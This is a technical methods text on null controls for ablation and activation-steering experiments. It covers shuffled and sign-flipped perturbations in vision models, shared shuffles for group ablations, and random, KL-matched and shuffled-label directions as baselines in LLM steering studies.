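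A single block can dominate the content share. In Swin-T, the first block dominates the denominator because ablating it lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. Without it, the share rises to about 0.43, roughly twice that of MambaVision-T, so the two models' similar shares depend on that block. In DeiT-Small, the first layer, where the nulls did much more damage than the ablation, supplies about three-quarters of the numerator. Without that layer, the published results give a share of about 0.46. The name "content share" is slightly misleading, because the squared effects count equally whether the ablation or the null did more damage.

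### One shuffle or ten

The content effect of Swin-T's first block was +1.65 points with one shuffle and +0.32 with ten. The damage at this block had a standard deviation of 1.32 points across shuffles, the largest of any block in the study.

Ten shuffles may still be too few here. The average of ten has a standard error of $1.32/\sqrt{10} = 0.42$ points, which is larger than the remaining effect. The study counts the effect as significant because its confidence interval, from 0.08 to 0.57, accounts for variation between samples of images but not between sets of shuffles.

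Most blocks don't have this problem. In MambaVision-T the standard deviation between shuffles was at most 0.08 points. In the second layer of DeiT-Small it was 0.29, far below the content effect of 4.2. Still, three blocks of MambaVision-B also looked content-specific with one shuffle but not with ten, so one shuffle is not enough to support claims about particular blocks.

### Accuracy, log-probability and rank

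In MambaVision-T, the ablations and nulls did similar damage to accuracy but had different effects on the log-probability of the correct class in almost every block. Ablating the first four Mamba mixers lowered this log-probability by about 0.01 to 0.05 nats more than the nulls did. For the last two attention mixers, the nulls lowered it by 0.04 to 0.10 nats more than the ablations did. Ablating the last mixer lowered accuracy by 0.19 points more than its nulls did, even though it lowered log-probability less.

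To interpret this, the study also measured the logarithm of the correct class's rank. Multiplying all logits by the same factor changes a model's confidence but not the order of the classes. At L2B4, the ablation raised the average log-rank by 0.0238, shuffling by 0.0235 and sign flips by 0.0229. Results were similar in the other blocks, so the study concludes that the differences in log-probability are shifts in confidence.

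MambaVision is especially prone to such shifts because it was trained on softened labels and blended images, which discourage confident predictions. Its average confidence is 61%, while its accuracy is 82%, so an intervention that sharpens the outputs can raise the average log-probability of the correct class even if it causes a few more errors.

However, rank can miss some of an ablation's effect. On the 82% of images that the model classifies correctly, the correct class already has rank 1. An ablation could greatly reduce its lead over the second class without changing the rank. The margin between the two classes would be a better measure on these images.

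### Whether the null is unnatural

Shuffling can move a large value into a channel whose values are normally small, and such an unusual input may disrupt the later layers. The nulls would then do too much damage and hide the content effect. This may have happened in the first layer of DeiT-Small, where ablation lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and shuffled perturbations of the same size lowered it by 10.1.

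Flipping signs avoids moving large values between channels. In MambaVision-T, it gave an average content effect of −0.005 points (90% interval −0.036 to +0.030), almost the same as shuffling. The damage at individual blocks was also similar (rank correlation 0.91). However, about half of the channels keep their sign, so they match the real perturbation exactly. The study therefore treats sign flips as a check on shuffling, not a replacement for it.

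Resample ablation, which inserts real outputs from other images, ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did (rank correlation 0.96), and ablating L2B4 again did the most damage. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation at seven blocks and significantly less at none. This is expected because resampling's perturbations are about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as mean ablation's, as the variance calculation for replacement values implies. The resampling results therefore support the ranking of blocks but can't be used to test whether the nulls match the damage.

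The channel statistics help explain why shuffling was fairly harmless in MambaVision. In L2B4, the largest channel of the output is about nine times the median channel, but the largest channel of the perturbation is only twice the median. A channel that is large on every image is also large in the mean, so most of it cancels in $\bar{x} - x$. Shuffling is more likely to do damage where the perturbation is concentrated in a few channels. Five blocks of MambaVision-T had such perturbations, and in four of them shuffling did more damage than flipping signs.

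These checks make the result for MambaVision-T fairly convincing, but the study reports only shuffled nulls for the first layer of DeiT-Small. Without sign flips, that layer's content effect of −8.75 points could mean either that its real perturbation is unusually harmless or that the shuffled ones are unusually harmful.

A null can also be built from directions the network already uses. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ablated sparse-autoencoder features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. As a control, they ablated other features active in the direct answer, chosen so that the total perturbation had a similar norm. Ablating the shared features substantially lowered the probability of the answer, while the control barely changed it. The size of the perturbation is therefore unlikely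 to explain the result, though the shared features could still differ from the others in other ways.

### Removing groups of blocks

Removing all six attention mixers from MambaVision-T at once lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. This would happen if the remaining blocks compensate when only one mixer is missing, but several random perturbations applied together might also lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

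A null for a group of blocks should apply the same shuffle to every block in a stage, which preserves the angles between their perturbations. Shuffling each perturbation in a different order makes them nearly perpendicular. Two perturbations of length 1 that originally pointed the same way then add up to a length of only about 1.4 instead of 2, which makes the null too mild. In MambaVision-T, switching from separate shuffles to a shared one raised the null damage for the attention group from 4.2 to 7.8 points.

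The table uses shared shuffles. The ratios compare the damage from the whole group with the summed damage from its blocks taken one at a time.

| Blocks removed | Real damage (points) | Null damage | Real ratio | Null ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, Mamba | 3.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| MambaVision-T, attention | 20.6 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| MambaVision-S, Mamba | 3.1 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
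| MambaVision-S, attention | 9.3 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| MambaVision-B, Mamba | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| MambaVision-B, attention | 9.1 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 1.4 |

Ablating each of the six groups did much more damage than random perturbations of matched size. L2B4 and the other attention mixers therefore carry content, even though ablating any one of them looks like a random perturbation.

The shared shuffle changes the conclusion for pairs of blocks. The study retested the four pairs of attention mixers that interacted most strongly. The nulls showed almost no interaction with separate shuffles, so the mixers in all four pairs seemed to compensate for each other in a way that depended on their content. But with a shared shuffle, the nulls interacted nearly as strongly as the real ablations in three of the four pairs. Only L2B4 and its neighbour L2B5 did significantly more damage together than the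 null predicted, by 0.84 points.

### Random directions in steering

The usual control for steering is to add a random direction of the same length. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories, using a direction meant to control the share of events that change relationships between characters. The model wrote 100 stories with each setting. The table shows the change in that share, in percentage points, compared with no steering.

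| Strength | Added direction | Subtracted direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The random direction lowered the share by 7 to 8 points. Compared with no steering, subtracting the steering direction seems more effective than adding it. Compared with the random direction, adding has the larger effect, at +23.7 points versus −17.8 for subtracting at strength 16. Jung and colleagues used only one random direction, which they call a limited control. With only one, we can't tell whether any disturbance makes the stories less social or whether this random direction happens to do so. Subtracting the same random direction would help, because a general disturbance should lower the share whether the direction is added or subtracted.

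A control perturbation also needs to change the model's outputs. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied prompts to which Llama-3.3-70B often replies with a clarifying question instead of an answer. Ablating a direction fitted to this behaviour, at every layer, reduced the number of such replies from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 on another 50 prompts. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 such replies, even though it changed the text of 42 and 44 of the replies.

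However, the two ablations probably differed in size. Both directions have length one, but ablating a direction removes only the part of the activation that lies along it. For a random direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, that part is typically $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the activation's length, or about 1% with this model's 8,192 dimensions. For a direction fitted to real differences between activations, it will often be larger. A size-matched null would subtract the same amount along the random direction as the real ablation removes along the fitted one.

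### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

Two directions of equal length can disturb a model's outputs by very different amounts. If a researcher adds a direction $v$ with a small strength $c$, the KL divergence on unrelated prompts is approximately

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the activations. If $v^\top F v$ is four times as large for one direction as for another, equal lengths give it four times the KL divergence, and halving its strength makes the two equal. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, recommend this kind of matching. The effect on a behaviour score $s$ is roughly $c$ times $v \cdot \nabla s$, where $\nabla s$ is the gradient of the score. Solving the formula above for $c$ turns this into

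$$\text{effect} \approx (v \cdot \nabla s)\left(\frac{2\kappa}{v^\top F v}\right)^{1/2}$$

Fixing $\kappa$ holds the amount of general disturbance constant, so directions differ only in how much they change the behaviour. The prompts used for matching have to be unrelated to the behaviour, because otherwise matching would penalise the change that steering is meant to cause.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared three controls at 109 settings, covering four models and seven behaviours such as refusal and excessive agreement with the user. Each steering direction was the average difference between activations on answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't. For each setting, Raj drew 20 random directions of the same length as the steering direction, 20 that matched its KL divergence on unrelated prompts, and 20 built from the original examples with shuffled labels. Raj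 shuffled the labels by swapping the two answers in each pair with probability one half before averaging.

Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while all three controls averaged less than 0.005. But such averages say little, because a random direction is about as likely to lower the probability as to raise it, and large effects in both directions cancel. The upper end of each control's distribution is more informative:

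| Control | Settings where steering exceeded the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|
| Same length | 96% |
| Same KL divergence on unrelated prompts | 84% |
| Shuffled labels | 72% |

With only 20 draws, this percentile lies between the two largest effects, and the smallest possible permutation p-value is 1/21. Raj therefore treats these percentages as descriptive statistics, not significance tests.

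### Why shuffled labels are a harder control

Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user regardless of the truth. They compared the real direction with three controls, which were plain random directions, directions from shuffled labels, and random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. They drew 320 directions for each control, enough for a proper test, and matched the KL divergence for every direction. The real direction changed the logit difference between the two answers by 4.23 on average.

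| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.23 | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixture of main directions | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The steering direction beat the first two controls at the study's strict 1% threshold, but not the shuffled-label control (corrected $p$ = 0.016). Four shuffled directions beat it, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they were close to copies of it.

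Such near-copies arise because swapping the labels of a pair only reverses the sign of that pair's difference. If all the differences pointed the same way, every shuffled average would be the real direction or its exact opposite, after rescaling to a standard length. More generally, let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ the real direction. The cosine between a shuffled direction and the real one has a standard deviation of about

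$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}(\|d_i\|)}$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because it shrinks the part along $u$ and the total length equally. Here $A$ was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. For plain random directions it was 0.014.

If the real direction fails to beat the shuffled-label controls, it may therefore be nothing special, or the controls may be too similar to it. Plain random directions are too easy to beat because they are almost perpendicular to the real one. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of cosines between the control directions and the real one alongside the $p$-value. This requires no further model runs and shows which explanation for a failure is more likely.

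Beating random directions also doesn't show that steering controls the intended concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from questions where the options A, B and C meant "taboo", "normal" and "expected". From the effect of steering, they subtracted the average effect of five random directions of equal length. With the original labels, steering increased the log-probability of the target answer relative to the alternative by 4.63 nats. They then changed the labels so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". Steering still favoured the original letter by 3.00 nats, but lowered the score for the intended meaning by 0.33. Most of the original gain had therefore come from the letters, and comparing against random directions of any size would not have revealed this.
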